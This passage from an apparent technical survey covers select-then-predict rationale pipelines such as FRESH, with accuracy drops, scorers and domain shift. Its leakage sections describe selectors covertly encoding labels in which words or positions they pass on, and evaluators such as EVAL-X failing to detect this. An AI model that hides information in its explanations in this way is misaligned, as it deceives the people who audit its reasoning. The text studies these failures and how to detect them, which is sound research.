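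Jacovi and Goldberg made the best-known argument that this is a flaw in the design itself. They call such rationales Trojan explanations. The selector could encode the class in the position or number of the words it selects, or in an arbitrary mapping such as commas for one class and full stops for another. It could also pass on evidence for every class but one, so that a lack of evidence indicates the remaining class. All of these codes satisfy the faithfulness guarantee.

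A classifier trained to predict each pipeline's decisions from the selection pattern alone, a string of ones and zeros with no words, tests whether leakage could happen in practice. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent for Lei and colleagues' jointly trained 2016 method and for FRESH.

| Data set | Guessing | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 50 | 60 | 52 |
| IMDB | 50 | 69 | 54 |
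| AG News (news topics) | 25 | 41 | 35 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33 | 33 | 39 |

The patterns contain information about the decision, and on three of these data sets FRESH's patterns contain less of it. But Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the test doesn't prove the predictors used this information. The patterns may also contain it for harmless reasons, since they reveal how long the text is, and informative words may appear in different places in sports and business news. In Evidence Inference, 39% of the test examples have the most common label, so FRESH's result there may be no better than always guessing that label.

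Jointly trained models provide stronger evidence. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) used a method called L2X to classify images of handwritten digits from a single pixel. Its accuracy was 96.0%, against 97.8% for a model that saw the whole image, an apparent drop of only 1.8 points. They then gave the same pixels to an evaluator trained on random subsets of pixels, which couldn't have learned to decode the selector's choices. Its accuracy was 11.4%, about what guessing among ten digits would give. The pixel's brightness therefore carried almost no information about the digit, and L2X's predictor must have been inferring the digit from the pixel's position.

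The paper also proves that joint training rewards this. If the input determines the label exactly and there are no more classes than input features, the best solution under a penalty on selected features uses at most one feature per example. *Hide&Seek* (2026) showed that leakage can also arise when the label depends only on which range a feature's value falls into.

Holvoet (2025) ran a similar test on text in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*. The task, from the FEVER data set, is to decide whether a document supports or refutes a claim, which is hardly possible without the claim. A BERT model given only the documents got 56% right. Holvoet then trained a selector and predictor jointly, with a penalty for selecting any word of the claim. The trained selector chose no words from the claim, yet the predictor still got 80% right when given a tenth of the text and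 78% when given a fifth. One rationale was almost entirely the words "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia" repeated, and the predictor correctly answered that the document supported the claim.

A BERT trained on full texts got only 49% right from the same rationales. Some of that gap may arise because this model wasn't trained on fragments, so the comparison with 56% is more convincing. The documents alone contain too little information for a score of 80%, so the selector must have supplied the rest through its choice of words. Some selectors also learned to leave out most of the claim without penalty, including as little as 2% of it depending on the random seed.

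Training the two parts separately, as in FRESH, removes the incentive to invent a code, but leakage remains possible. Holvoet recommends trying separate training, assuming that this behavior arises only when the parts train together. Zheng and colleagues, however, describe a pipeline of separately trained parts that leaks completely. A full-text classifier labels the review. The selector then picks the first word if the label is positive and the first two if it is negative, and a new classifier trains on these selections. The new classifier can match the full-text classifier's accuracy just by counting words.

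Importance scores can accidentally create regularities in the selection of words, and a predictor trained on the rationales will learn any that help. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) tested this on artificial logic tasks by masking low-scoring inputs and retraining models on what was left. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and several other scorers rarely put information into the masking pattern on simple tasks, but on more complex tasks the pattern consistently carried some. It is unclear how much this matters for reviews or news articles, since ordinary text is very different from logic puzzles.

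### Checking a measured drop for leakage

One quick check is to give the predictor the whole text. In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that some jointly trained predictors did well on rationales but failed on full texts. In one example, the entire rationale for a negative beer review was a hyphen. But a predictor trained only on fragments may also fail on full texts because they are longer, so a bad result is a reason to investigate further but doesn't establish the cause.

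An independent evaluator like the one in the digit experiment is more informative. Trained on random subsets of the words in the 100 invented reviews, it would score the same as the pipelines' own predictors when the selector doesn't leak the label: 80% with the selector that always picks "good" or "bad", 90% with the one that prefers "not", and 100% with two-word rationales. With the leaking selector, it would have to guess on the 20 reviews with "not" and would score about 90% instead of 100%, so the measured drop in accuracy would be about 10 points instead of zero.

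The 2021 evaluator, EVAL-X, is trained on text in which each word is kept with a probability of one half. It therefore sees about 120 words of a 240-word review, which prepares it poorly for judging a five-word rationale. Training on random rationales of the length the pipeline uses would make more sense. The model from the random-rationale control was already trained this way, so the builder only has to run it on the selected rationales. But short random rationales rarely contain the decisive words, so this model may underrate honest rationales as well.

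EVAL-X can also miss rationales that encode the label. Hsia and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built ten-word rationales for film reviews to encode a model's predicted labels, choosing words by how strongly they are associated with each label. EVAL-X did not detect the encoding because its accuracy on these rationales, 83.7%, was above the paper's cutoff.

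*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) shows how convincing such a rationale can look, using the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." The selector identifies "not great" as the verdict on the film but sends "terrible" to the predictor instead, because that word is a more reliable sign of a negative review. The user sees "terrible" as the rationale, although it describes the reviewer's day rather than the film.

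They define leakage as a statistical dependence between the label and the selector's choice of positions, given the words at those positions. They measure it as mutual information, the average number of bits that the choice adds about the label. In the invented reviews, "not" comes first in 20 reviews, half of them negative, but all ten in which the leaking selector picks it are negative, so the choice adds one bit. The same is true when it picks "film", so the average over all 100 reviews is 0.2 bits. The selector that prefers "not" always picks the first word, and the honest two-word selector always picks the first two. Both get zero because a choice that never varies can't add information.

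Puli and colleagues also prove that a score they call FRESH fails to detect leakage. However, they describe it as a test of how well the *unselected* text predicts the label, whereas Jain and colleagues' predictor uses the selected text, so the proof doesn't directly apply to the accuracy drop. Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, combines EVAL-X with a penalty for the added information. Using it, they found leakage in a large language model's explanations of the sentiment of film reviews.

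## How the cost differs from task to task

In published tests, FRESH lost about 1 point out of 100 on film reviews and almost 39 on commonsense questions. Part of this variation comes from differences in the studies' models, scorers and rationale lengths. The rest depends on the task, mainly on whether a short extract can hold enough evidence for the label.

### The five tasks in the original study

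Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five English data sets in 2020. Besides the SST sentences and the MultiRC passages, they used whole film reviews (Movies), short news items (AG News) and abstracts from medical trials (Evidence Inference). The classifier sorts the news items into science, sports, business and world news. For each trial, it receives a treatment, a comparator and an outcome, and picks which of three possible relationships the abstract reports.

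The table compares the full-input model with the best of four FRESH variants, each combining attention or gradient scores with top-k or contiguous rationales. Results are macro F1, and chance is one divided by the number of classes.

| Data set | Average words per text | Words kept | Full-input model | Best predictor | Accuracy drop | Share retained above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 17 | about 3 (20%) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 78% |
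| AG News | 30 | 6 (20%) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 96% |
| Evidence Inference | 349 | 35 (10%) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 87% |
| Movies | 728 | 218 (30%) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 98% |
| MultiRC | 297 | 59 (20%) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 94% |

The rationale lengths differ because Jain and colleagues set them to the average share of the text that human annotators had marked as evidence, rounded to the nearest ten percent. For SST and AG News, which had no such annotations, they used 20%. Movies therefore got the longest rationales, both in words and as a share of the text. That length is generous, since annotators marked 31% of the average test review but only 9% of the average training review.

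SST has the largest drop with each of the four variants, and Movies has the smallest or ties for it. The order of the tasks in between is less certain. The best Evidence Inference predictor scored anywhere from 0.59 to 0.73 depending on the random seed, so its drop of 0.05 is a rough figure. On MultiRC the drop is 0.01 or 0.02 with gradient scores but 0.05 with attention.

### The same pipeline rebuilt on BigBird

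Chan and colleagues ran FRESH as a baseline for their own method on three of the same data sets and two others, e-SNLI and CoS-E. In e-SNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. CoS-E consists of multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. The scores below are accuracy for SST and CoS-E and macro F1 for the rest, with standard deviations for the predictor.

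| Data set | Full-input model | FRESH predictor | Accuracy drop | Share retained above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 0.953 | 0.940 (±0.014) | 0.013 | 97% |
| MultiRC | 0.698 | 0.645 (±0.034) | 0.053 | 73% |
| SST | 0.938 | 0.788 (±0.065) | 0.150 | 66% |
| e-SNLI | 0.908 | 0.729 (±0.087) | 0.179 | 69% |
| CoS-E | 0.636 | 0.248 (±0.035) | 0.388 | 11% |

Chan and colleagues state that all their results are averages over three random seeds and five rationale lengths (1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens). Taken literally, each FRESH score is the mean of fifteen runs with very different amounts of text. For a 17-word SST sentence, the rationale lengths range from less than one word to eight or nine words.

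### Why the two studies disagree on SST

On Movies, the two drops are nearly identical. On SST, they are 0.09 and 0.15, and most of that difference comes from the full-input models. Those models score 0.90 and 0.94, which accounts for 0.04 of the 0.06 difference, and the remaining 0.02 comes from the predictors, which score 0.81 and 0.79.

The likely reason is that Jain and colleagues trained only the top two layers of BERT, which may have hurt their full-input model more than it hurt the predictor. If so, the loss from choosing FRESH over a well-trained ordinary classifier would be larger than 0.09. The switch from macro F1 to accuracy hardly matters here, because half the SST test sentences are positive and half negative.

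The remaining 0.02 may come from the scores or from the lengths. Chan and colleagues' three-step integrated gradients evidently missed many of the words that mattered most to the full-input model. When they deleted the highest-scoring tokens from SST sentences, the model's confidence in its prediction fell by 0.119 with three-step scores and by 0.265 with 50-step scores. (This fall in confidence is known as comprehensiveness.) The three-step scores still led to a better predictor than the plain gradients in the 2020 study, which reached only 0.70 and 0.68 on SST. Jain and colleagues reached 0.81 with attention.

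The spread of the results suggests that Chan and colleagues averaged across rationale lengths. The best SST predictor in the 2020 study stayed between 0.80 and 0.82 across random seeds, so seeds alone are unlikely to explain a standard deviation of 0.065. Combining runs that used one-word rationales with runs that used eight-word rationales could easily produce it.

When the alternative is a strong full-input model, 0.15 is the more realistic initial estimate of the performance loss. A better scorer and a fixed rationale length of 20% would probably reduce it.

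### Long reviews repeat their verdict

Select-then-predict pipelines lose little accuracy on Movies because a reviewer who dislikes a film tends to say so more than once. A selector can miss most of these statements and still pass one to the predictor.

A small calculation shows how quickly repetition helps. Suppose a review states its verdict *n* times, and each statement has an independent probability *q* of ending up in the rationale. A reader who sees at least one of them gets the label right, and a reader who sees none has to guess between two labels. The expected accuracy is then

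accuracy = 1 − ½ · (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Selecting 30% of the sentences at random would give a *q* of roughly 0.3. At *q* = 0.3, accuracy is 65% for a review with one verdict, 83% with three and 92% with five.

Jain and colleagues' experiment with human readers allows a rough comparison. The table shows the share of correct majority answers on Movies and MultiRC.

| Extract shown to readers | Movies | MultiRC |
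|---|---|---|
| Evidence marked by people | 99% | 87% |
| FRESH, contiguous | 92% | 69% |
| Random, contiguous | 84% | 65% |
| FRESH, scattered words | 87% | 65% |
| Random, scattered words | 65% | 58% |

Random passages from film reviews gave 84% accuracy, about what the formula predicts for three verdicts per review. The match is only weak support for the formula, because each passage is a single block of text and verdicts often cluster at the end of a review.

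Repetition helps less when random words are picked one by one, because this breaks up phrases like "a waste of time". Readers rated their confidence at 2.1 out of 4 for scattered random words and 3.2 for random passages.

Chan and colleagues' result on Movies also fits this explanation. If their average includes rationales of 1% of the text, some of their predictors received only seven or eight words of a typical review, yet the mean drop was only 0.013.

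### Short texts leave little room for mistakes

The small word budget may not explain the drop on SST, where sentences are short and the predictor gets only three or four words. AG News texts are also short and the predictor gets only six words, but the drop is just 0.03.

The difference comes from how many words indicate the label. In the invented news item "Shares in the phone maker fell after it cut its profit forecast", the words "shares", "profit" and "forecast" each point to business news, and any one of them would probably be enough to classify it. A full film review repeats its evidence in a similar way over several paragraphs, but a single sentence from a review often has only one or two words that determine the label.

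However, those one or two words would easily fit into the budget. Chan and colleagues print several SST sentences with the words that people had marked as evidence. In "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", the marked words are "bad" and "ridiculous". In a sentence about names worth remembering "in order to avoid them in the future", the only marked word is "avoid". A selector allowed three words could have passed on all the marked evidence in either case.

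The 2020 scores also suggest that the choice of words matters more than their number. With the same 20% of each SST sentence selected, the four FRESH variants ranged from 0.68 to 0.81. On Movies, they ranged only from 0.93 to 0.94. In a long review, a poor scorer selects some filler, but it selects enough words to include the reviewer's verdict somewhere. In a 17-word sentence, 20% is about three words, so two words of filler may take up most of the selection.

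Some sentences do need more than three words. "Not" may be far from the word it negates, and a sentence like "the plot is thin but the acting shines" takes more context to judge. Neither study reports how many SST sentences are like this, so we can't tell how much of the drop would remain with a perfect selector.

### The small drop on MultiRC may reflect a weak full-input model

Going by the 2020 drops, MultiRC loses as little accuracy as Movies. That would be surprising, because a MultiRC passage usually doesn't repeat its evidence the way a film review does. In one example from Jain and colleagues, the question asks how a mirror reflection differs from the actual image, and the proposed answer is that they are exactly the same. Most of the passage is about the reader waving at a mirror. The statement that the image is reversed comes only towards the end, and without it a reader has little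 evidence for judging the answer.

The human results suggest that the drop was also small because the full-input model evidently failed to use much of the useful information in the passages, so hiding most of the text took little away from it. People who saw only the marked evidence judged 87% of the answers correctly, while the model scored 0.68 with the whole passage. The human figure is accuracy and the model's is macro F1, but the gap is too wide for that difference to be the main cause. Carton and colleagues' BERT result also supports this explanation, since the model's accuracy rose when it received only the marked sentences.

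On MultiRC, people reading FRESH's contiguous rationales got 69%, close to the predictor's 0.67. Their accuracy was 18 points lower with these rationales than with the marked evidence, whereas the model's drop from full text was 1 point. On Movies, the gap for human readers was 7 points. These gaps only approximate the human drop from full text, because nobody in the study labelled complete texts. Still, the gap is much larger on MultiRC than on Movies, as one would expect from the way evidence is spread through the two kinds of text.

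The gap between FRESH and random passages on MultiRC was only 4 points. A share *p* measured on 100 examples has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100), which is nearly 5 points here, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 6.6 points. The study therefore does not clearly show that FRESH's selector found better passages than chance did. Readers were also no more confident with FRESH's passages (2.8 out of 4) than with random ones (2.9). With the contiguous rationales from Lei and colleagues' jointly trained method, readers got only 57% right, the same accuracy as always guessing the more common label in the MultiRC test set.

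The gap between the marked evidence and FRESH's rationales is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Short extracts that answer most MultiRC questions exist, but the selector mostly failed to find them. As full-input models get better at using the passage, the measured drop will grow unless selectors improve too. Chan and colleagues already measured a drop of 0.05 with a somewhat stronger full-input model, though their different scorer and lengths may have contributed.

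In Evidence Inference, as in MultiRC, the classifier gets a question and the evidence tends to be in one place. Annotators marked about a tenth of each abstract as evidence. Jain and colleagues left this data set out of the human experiment because it requires expert knowledge, so there is no similar check on its drop of 0.05. They also used only abstracts, although the original data set contains full articles. Finding the right sentence in a full article would be harder, and the drop could well be larger.

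### Tasks for which no extract is enough

All the tasks so far have labels that a reader could in principle justify by pointing to part of the text. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) argue that select-then-predict pipelines depend on this. They call the assumption **sufficiency**, meaning that the rationale alone must be enough to make the prediction. They consider it reasonable for information extraction tasks such as sentiment, news topics and MultiRC, where some subset of the words predicts the label. They reject it for tasks that require reasoning or everyday knowledge, because part of the justification isn't in the text.

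One CoS-E question is about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". No selection of words from the question states that people usually meet friends to enjoy themselves, but a human annotator's explanation does: "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore studied pipelines whose rationales are newly written text instead of extracts. One model generates an explanation from the input, and a second model predicts the label from that explanation. For CoS-E, the second model also receives the answer choices, but not the question. Both models are versions of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, about twice as many as BERT-base. The table gives accuracy in percent. CoS-E appears twice because an early version has three answer choices per question and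 a later one has five.

| Input to the model that predicts the label | e-SNLI | CoS-E, three choices | CoS-E, five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |
| Explanation written by the first model | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| Explanation written by a person | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Full input and explanation written by a person | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |
| Random guessing | 33.33 | 33.33 | 20.00 |

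The evidence against sufficiency comes from the two rows with human explanations. These explanations are as good as a pipeline could be expected to produce, yet adding the original input raised accuracy by 5.6 points on the three-choice questions and 12.2 points on the five-choice ones. The people who wrote them assumed that the reader would know the question, but the second model doesn't receive it and has to guess what "a good time" is an answer to.

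On e-SNLI, the gain was only about 1 point. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which required annotators to write explanations that made sense on their own. Some explanations still don't, such as "A woman is not a person", an example they take from earlier work, which could support either contradiction or entailment depending on the sentence pair.

A missing question is only one reason these pipelines lose accuracy, and it may not be the main one. Replacing human explanations with the first model's lowered accuracy by 31 points on the three-choice questions and 23 points on the five-choice ones. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because the annotators knew the correct answer when they wrote their explanations and the first model did not. That knowledge also explains how a human explanation alone could beat the full input in every column.

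These results don't apply directly to FRESH. A model that writes its own text can state its answer in that text, which a selector can't do. One human explanation in e-SNLI reads "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." A predictor hardly needs the original sentences to infer the label "neutral" from this. This may be why the written explanations lowered performance on e-SNLI by less than 2 points while Chan and colleagues' extracts lowered it by 18, although the models and metrics also differ.

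FRESH keeps the question visible when there is a separate passage to select from, so the objection about missing questions doesn't apply to its MultiRC and Evidence Inference results. The pipeline can still do badly on a task that meets the sufficiency assumption. Wiegreffe and colleagues support that assumption by citing Jain and colleagues' human readers, who labelled texts accurately from rationales alone. The readers did so for film reviews, but on MultiRC, FRESH's rationales usually didn't give them sufficient extracts, even though such extracts existed.

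### What the CoS-E predictor could see

CoS-E questions come without a passage. Chan and colleagues have the model join the question to each answer choice, score every pair and pick the highest-scoring one. The selector chooses its tokens from this joined text, so every token it drops comes from the question or the answer. In one of their examples, the question is what a friend who is greeting someone would say, and the choices are "say hello", "greet", "associate", "socialize" and "smile". A predictor might still score a pair correctly from "friend … hello", but "what … they" leaves out both the situation and the proposed answer.

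The budget was also small for such a short text. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that the average question in the five-choice version has about 13 tokens, and that people marked 53% of the tokens as relevant. Chan and colleagues averaged results over five rationale lengths, four of which were less than half that percentage. In e-SNLI, where people marked 21% of the tokens, the budget was closer to what they considered necessary, and the pipeline kept 69% of its advantage over chance, compared with 11% on the multiple-choice questions.

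Still, a score of 24.8% with five choices is close to the 20% expected from guessing, so the setup may be part of the problem. When Chan and colleagues trained the selector on human-marked words, the predictor did no better, at 20.4%, although half of a question, chosen by a person, should contain some information about the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues' second model never saw the question but always had the full list of choices, and it reached 45%. The CoS-E result is good evidence against selecting words from a short question and its answer choices together, but weaker evidence about how much accuracy selection would lose if the choices stayed visible.

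### Measurements on larger language models

Most of these figures come from models with no more than a few hundred million parameters. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with two models of about eight billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The task is to predict from an investigator's report whether a death was an overdose. The selector, a small medical language model, compares each sentence with a list of features drawn up by experts, such as injection equipment at the scene or a history of opioid use, and passes every sentence that matches at least one feature to the predictor. The table gives macro F1 on 927 test reports.

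| Input to the classifier | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.811 | 0.766 |
| Selected sentences only | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| Full report and selected sentences | 0.829 | 0.831 |

The drop is 0.033 for Llama and nearly zero for Qwen, but the last row casts doubt on the Qwen figure. Adding the selected sentences to the full report raised Qwen's score by 0.065, even though they are exact copies from the report and give the classifier no new text. The Qwen model trained on full reports must have failed to use evidence it already had, much like the full-input model on MultiRC. Compared with the versions that received both the report and the selected sentences, those that received only the selected sentences scored 0.051 lower for Llama and 0.066 lower for Qwen. The versions that received both are not select-then-predict pipelines, because their classifiers read the whole report.

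Gupta and colleagues also describe an overdose death that the pipeline missed because of the selector. The selected sentences stated that no illicit drugs were found and that, according to the family, the person was not known to use drugs or alcohol. Given those sentences, "not an overdose" was a sensible answer. When evidence is scattered and partly contradictory, a selector can lower accuracy by passing on only one side of it.

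The cost can also differ between two tasks on the same documents. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) tested language models on finding the hypothesis behind a reported finding and then the statistical evidence for it. These are extraction tasks, and the models were prompted, not retrained on selected text, so the scores aren't accuracy drops in the strict sense. For hypotheses, selection raised the average F1 score from 0.39 with the full article to 0.50 with the five passages chosen by the best selector. The paper attributes the gain to removing the many paragraphs that are on the right topic but don't state the hypothesis.

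For statistical evidence, the models scored 0.20 with five passages from a standard search method, 0.23 with ten, and 0.25 with twenty, compared with 0.24 for the full article. Given the correct paragraphs, they scored between 0.47 and 0.55, about twice their score with the full article. The loss with five passages therefore came from selecting the wrong ones, not from hiding most of the article.

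## How the importance method and a change of data affect the cost

If a pipeline loses accuracy because its selector picks the wrong words, a better scorer can recover part of the loss without lengthening the rationale. In one set of experiments with BERT, two pipelines that each kept 2% of every film review and differed only in the scorer ended up 28 points apart on a 100-point scale. Scorers that do about equally well on familiar texts can also perform differently on texts from a new source.

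Jain and colleagues compared two scorers for FRESH in 2020, attention weights and gradients. The table gives macro F1.

| Data set | Full-input model | Attention, top-k | Attention, contiguous | Gradients, top-k | Gradients, contiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| AG News | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
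| Movies | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Attention was clearly better than gradients on SST and AG News but clearly worse on MultiRC. On these three data sets, the worst run with the better scorer beat the best run with the other one, so random seeds don't explain the difference. On Evidence Inference the runs overlapped. Jain and colleagues also count Movies as a win for gradients, but the best score was 0.94 with either scorer. They don't explain the reversal on MultiRC, so it is unclear whether gradients suit reading comprehension in general or just this data set.

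### Five scorers on six sets of reviews

Chrysostomou and Aletras ran a wider comparison in 2022, with BERT-base as both support model and predictor and five random seeds. They compared plain attention, input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and scaled attention. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, so a word scores highly only if changing its weight would change the prediction.

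All six data sets consist of reviews. SST, IMDB and Yelp have two classes, while the three Amazon sets add a neutral class. Between 87% and 94% of the test reviews in each Amazon set are positive, which helps explain why even the full-input model gets a macro F1 of only about 70 on them. The scores below are for top-k rationales, out of 100.

| Data set | Text kept | Full-input model | Scaled attention | DeepLIFT | Attention | Input times gradient |
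|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 90.1 | 87.7 | 84.4 | 81.1 | 76.3 |
| IMDB | 2% | 91.1 | 87.9 | 87.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| Yelp | 10% | 96.9 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 90.4 | 70.5 |
| Amazon, digital music | 20% | 70.6 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 63.4 | 51.9 |
| Amazon, pantry | 20% | 70.2 | 67.3 | 67.2 | 62.6 | 48.6 |
| Amazon, instruments | 20% | 71.5 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 62.1 | 45.6 |

Integrated gradients is missing here because several of its published results match another scorer's exactly, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error. On SST, IMDB and Yelp, where its results are distinct, it scored 76.8, 59.7 and 71.9, similar to the scores for input times gradient.

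Averaged over the six data sets, the accuracy drop is 2.9 points with scaled attention, 3.8 with DeepLIFT, 8.4 with plain attention and 23 with input times gradient. On IMDB, where the predictor receives about five words of each review, scaled attention keeps 92% of the full-input model's advantage over chance, while input times gradient keeps 24%. Scaled attention also came first on all six data sets when the rationales were contiguous.

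In both studies, plain attention scored 81 on SST and a full-input model scored 90. Scaled attention closed most of that gap with the same three or four words per sentence. Most of the 2020 drop on SST therefore came from the importance method, and a perfect selector would lose at most 2.4 points against this full-input model. The loss would probably be larger against the stronger BigBird model that Chan and colleagues trained, which reached 93.8% accuracy.

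Chrysostomou and Aletras don't say why scaled attention beats plain attention, but the definitions suggest a reason. The classification token can give a large weight to a position that barely affects the answer, such as a full stop, and the gradient then reduces that position's score. The poor performance of input times gradient is harder to explain. One possible cause is saturation, where the model is so confident that small changes to the input hardly affect its output, and the gradients become small and uninformative. But integrated gradients is designed to correct for saturation, and it did no better.

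These rankings may not carry over when the support model is a newer language model. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) applied input times gradient and a related method to Mistral and Llama 3. The highest-scoring tokens were often structural or formatting tokens, which the models need to process and separate parts of the input, rather than evidence for the label. With such a model, the selector has to exclude the prompt's formatting from the ranking, just as FRESH excludes BERT's markers.

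### Why faithfulness scores are a poor guide to accuracy

Training a predictor for every candidate scorer takes time, so it would be convenient to choose one by a quicker test. Two common tests need only the full-input model. **Sufficiency** measures how well that model keeps its prediction when it receives only the rationale. (Wiegreffe and colleagues use the same word for an assumption about tasks.) **Comprehensiveness** measures how far its confidence falls when the rationale is removed. Let *p*(·) be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts from the full text *x*, and *r* the rationale:

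sufficiency: *S*(*r*) = 1 − max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r*))

comprehensiveness: *C*(*r*) = max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*))

Chrysostomou and Aletras rescale both by the model's behaviour on an all-zero input, written ∅ here:

normalized sufficiency = (*S*(*r*) − *S*(∅)) / (1 − *S*(∅))

normalized comprehensiveness = *C*(*r*) / (1 − *S*(∅))

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a review being negative. That probability is 0.80 with the rationale alone, 0.60 with the rationale removed, and 0.50 with the all-zero input. Then *S*(*r*) is 0.85 and *S*(∅) is 0.55, so normalized sufficiency is 0.30/0.45, or 0.67. Normalized comprehensiveness is 0.35/0.45, or 0.78. Chrysostomou and Aletras averaged each measure over rationales of 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text.

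They expected scorers that did well on these tests to produce better predictors. To check, they ranked the scorers by each of the two measures and by the predictor's macro F1, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Across 18 combinations of training and test data, this gave 36 correlations, of which only four were significant. They concluded that neither measure can serve as an early indicator of FRESH's performance.

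The test was too small to rule out a moderate relationship, because with five scorers in each ranking, a correlation has to reach about 0.9 to be significant. The 18 correlations for sufficiency average 0.41, and 16 are positive. Scaled attention also ranked first on both measures for all six data sets when the training and test texts came from the same source, and it produced the best predictors there.

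However, someone relying on sufficiency and comprehensiveness would have rejected DeepLIFT, the runner-up. On the pantry reviews, its sufficiency was 0.19, below the 0.25 for randomly chosen words, and its comprehensiveness was also below random. Input times gradient beat random selection on both measures. Yet the DeepLIFT predictor scored 67.2, almost as much as the best one, while the input-times-gradient predictor scored 48.6.

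Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, found the same contradiction in news articles. On AG News, sufficiency was slightly below random for DeepLIFT and about 1.3 times the random score for input times gradient. Yet the predictor scored higher with DeepLIFT (86.7) than with input times gradient (81.5), compared with 89.1 for the full-input model.

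Sufficiency and FRESH's macro F1 can disagree because sufficiency tests the original model, which was not trained on fragments, whereas FRESH trains a new model on them. They could also disagree because sufficiency concerns the full-input model's own prediction, while macro F1 concerns the true label. Zhao and colleagues tested the second explanation by training predictors to reproduce the full-input model's predictions. On Yelp reviews newer than the training data, predictors given DeepLIFT rationales matched that model about 80% of the time, compared with 55% for input times gradient. The words DeepLIFT selected contained enough information to recover the model's decision, even though the model itself could not recover it from them.

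Some of DeepLIFT's advantage may come from label leakage, which neither study checked. But a builder has to train the predictor to find out how accurate it will be. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) also supports this. It found that good sufficiency scores did not predict whether rationales would improve a classifier, and concluded that sufficiency reflects how the text outside the rationale affects the model's predictions.

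### Reviews from another domain

On unfamiliar texts, the support model may give high scores to the wrong words, and the predictor may predict the wrong label from the words it gets. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained pipelines on each of six data sets and tested each pipeline on two others without retraining. The table gives macro F1 for top-k rationales.

| Trained on | Tested on | Full-input model | Scaled attention | DeepLIFT |
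|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | IMDB | 84.3 | 81.8 | 64.0 |
| SST | Yelp | 87.9 | 88.1 | 75.4 |
| IMDB | SST | 85.8 | 80.9 | 70.1 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 91.0 | 87.8 | 79.4 |
| Yelp | SST | 86.8 | 59.3 | 67.2 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 88.6 | 78.0 | 66.6 |
| Digital music | Instruments | 61.2 | 58.0 | 57.4 |
| Digital music | Pantry | 64.6 | 59.1 | 56.5 |
| Pantry | Digital music | 59.5 | 57.7 | 56.2 |
| Pantry | Instruments | 64.5 | 63.8 | 63.6 |
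| Instruments | Digital music | 61.3 | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| Instruments | Pantry | 68.2 | 64.5 | 63.1 |

With scaled attention, the median drop is 3.2 points, only slightly more than the 2.9-point average on familiar data. Chrysostomou and Aletras report no significant loss for five of the 12 pairs with scaled attention or DeepLIFT: SST to Yelp, and every Amazon pair except the two tested on pantry reviews. That count may be too high, because Welch's test on their published means and standard deviations gives *t* between 3.6 and 4.4 for three of the five, which would normally be significant. Still, none of the five drops exceeds 3.2 points with scaled attention.

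DeepLIFT deteriorates much more than scaled attention when the data change. It was within a point of scaled attention on familiar IMDB and Yelp reviews, but it scores 12 to 22 points below the full-input model on the six training and test pairs formed from SST, IMDB and Yelp.

The pipeline using scaled attention also failed when it was trained on Yelp, mostly restaurant reviews, and tested on SST. It scored 59.3, while the full-input model trained on the same reviews scored 86.8. The predictor was also badly overconfident, so a user who relied on its confidence score would have had little warning of its errors. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 33.5 points, compared with 8.5 for the full-input model.

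An example from the paper suggests that the accuracy loss comes from the selector. In the SST sentence "A painfully funny ode to toad behavior", support models trained on film reviews gave high scores to "funny". The one trained on Yelp focused mostly on "behavior", which Chrysostomou and Aletras consider more relevant to restaurants than to films. A predictor given only that word can do little better than guess the sentiment.

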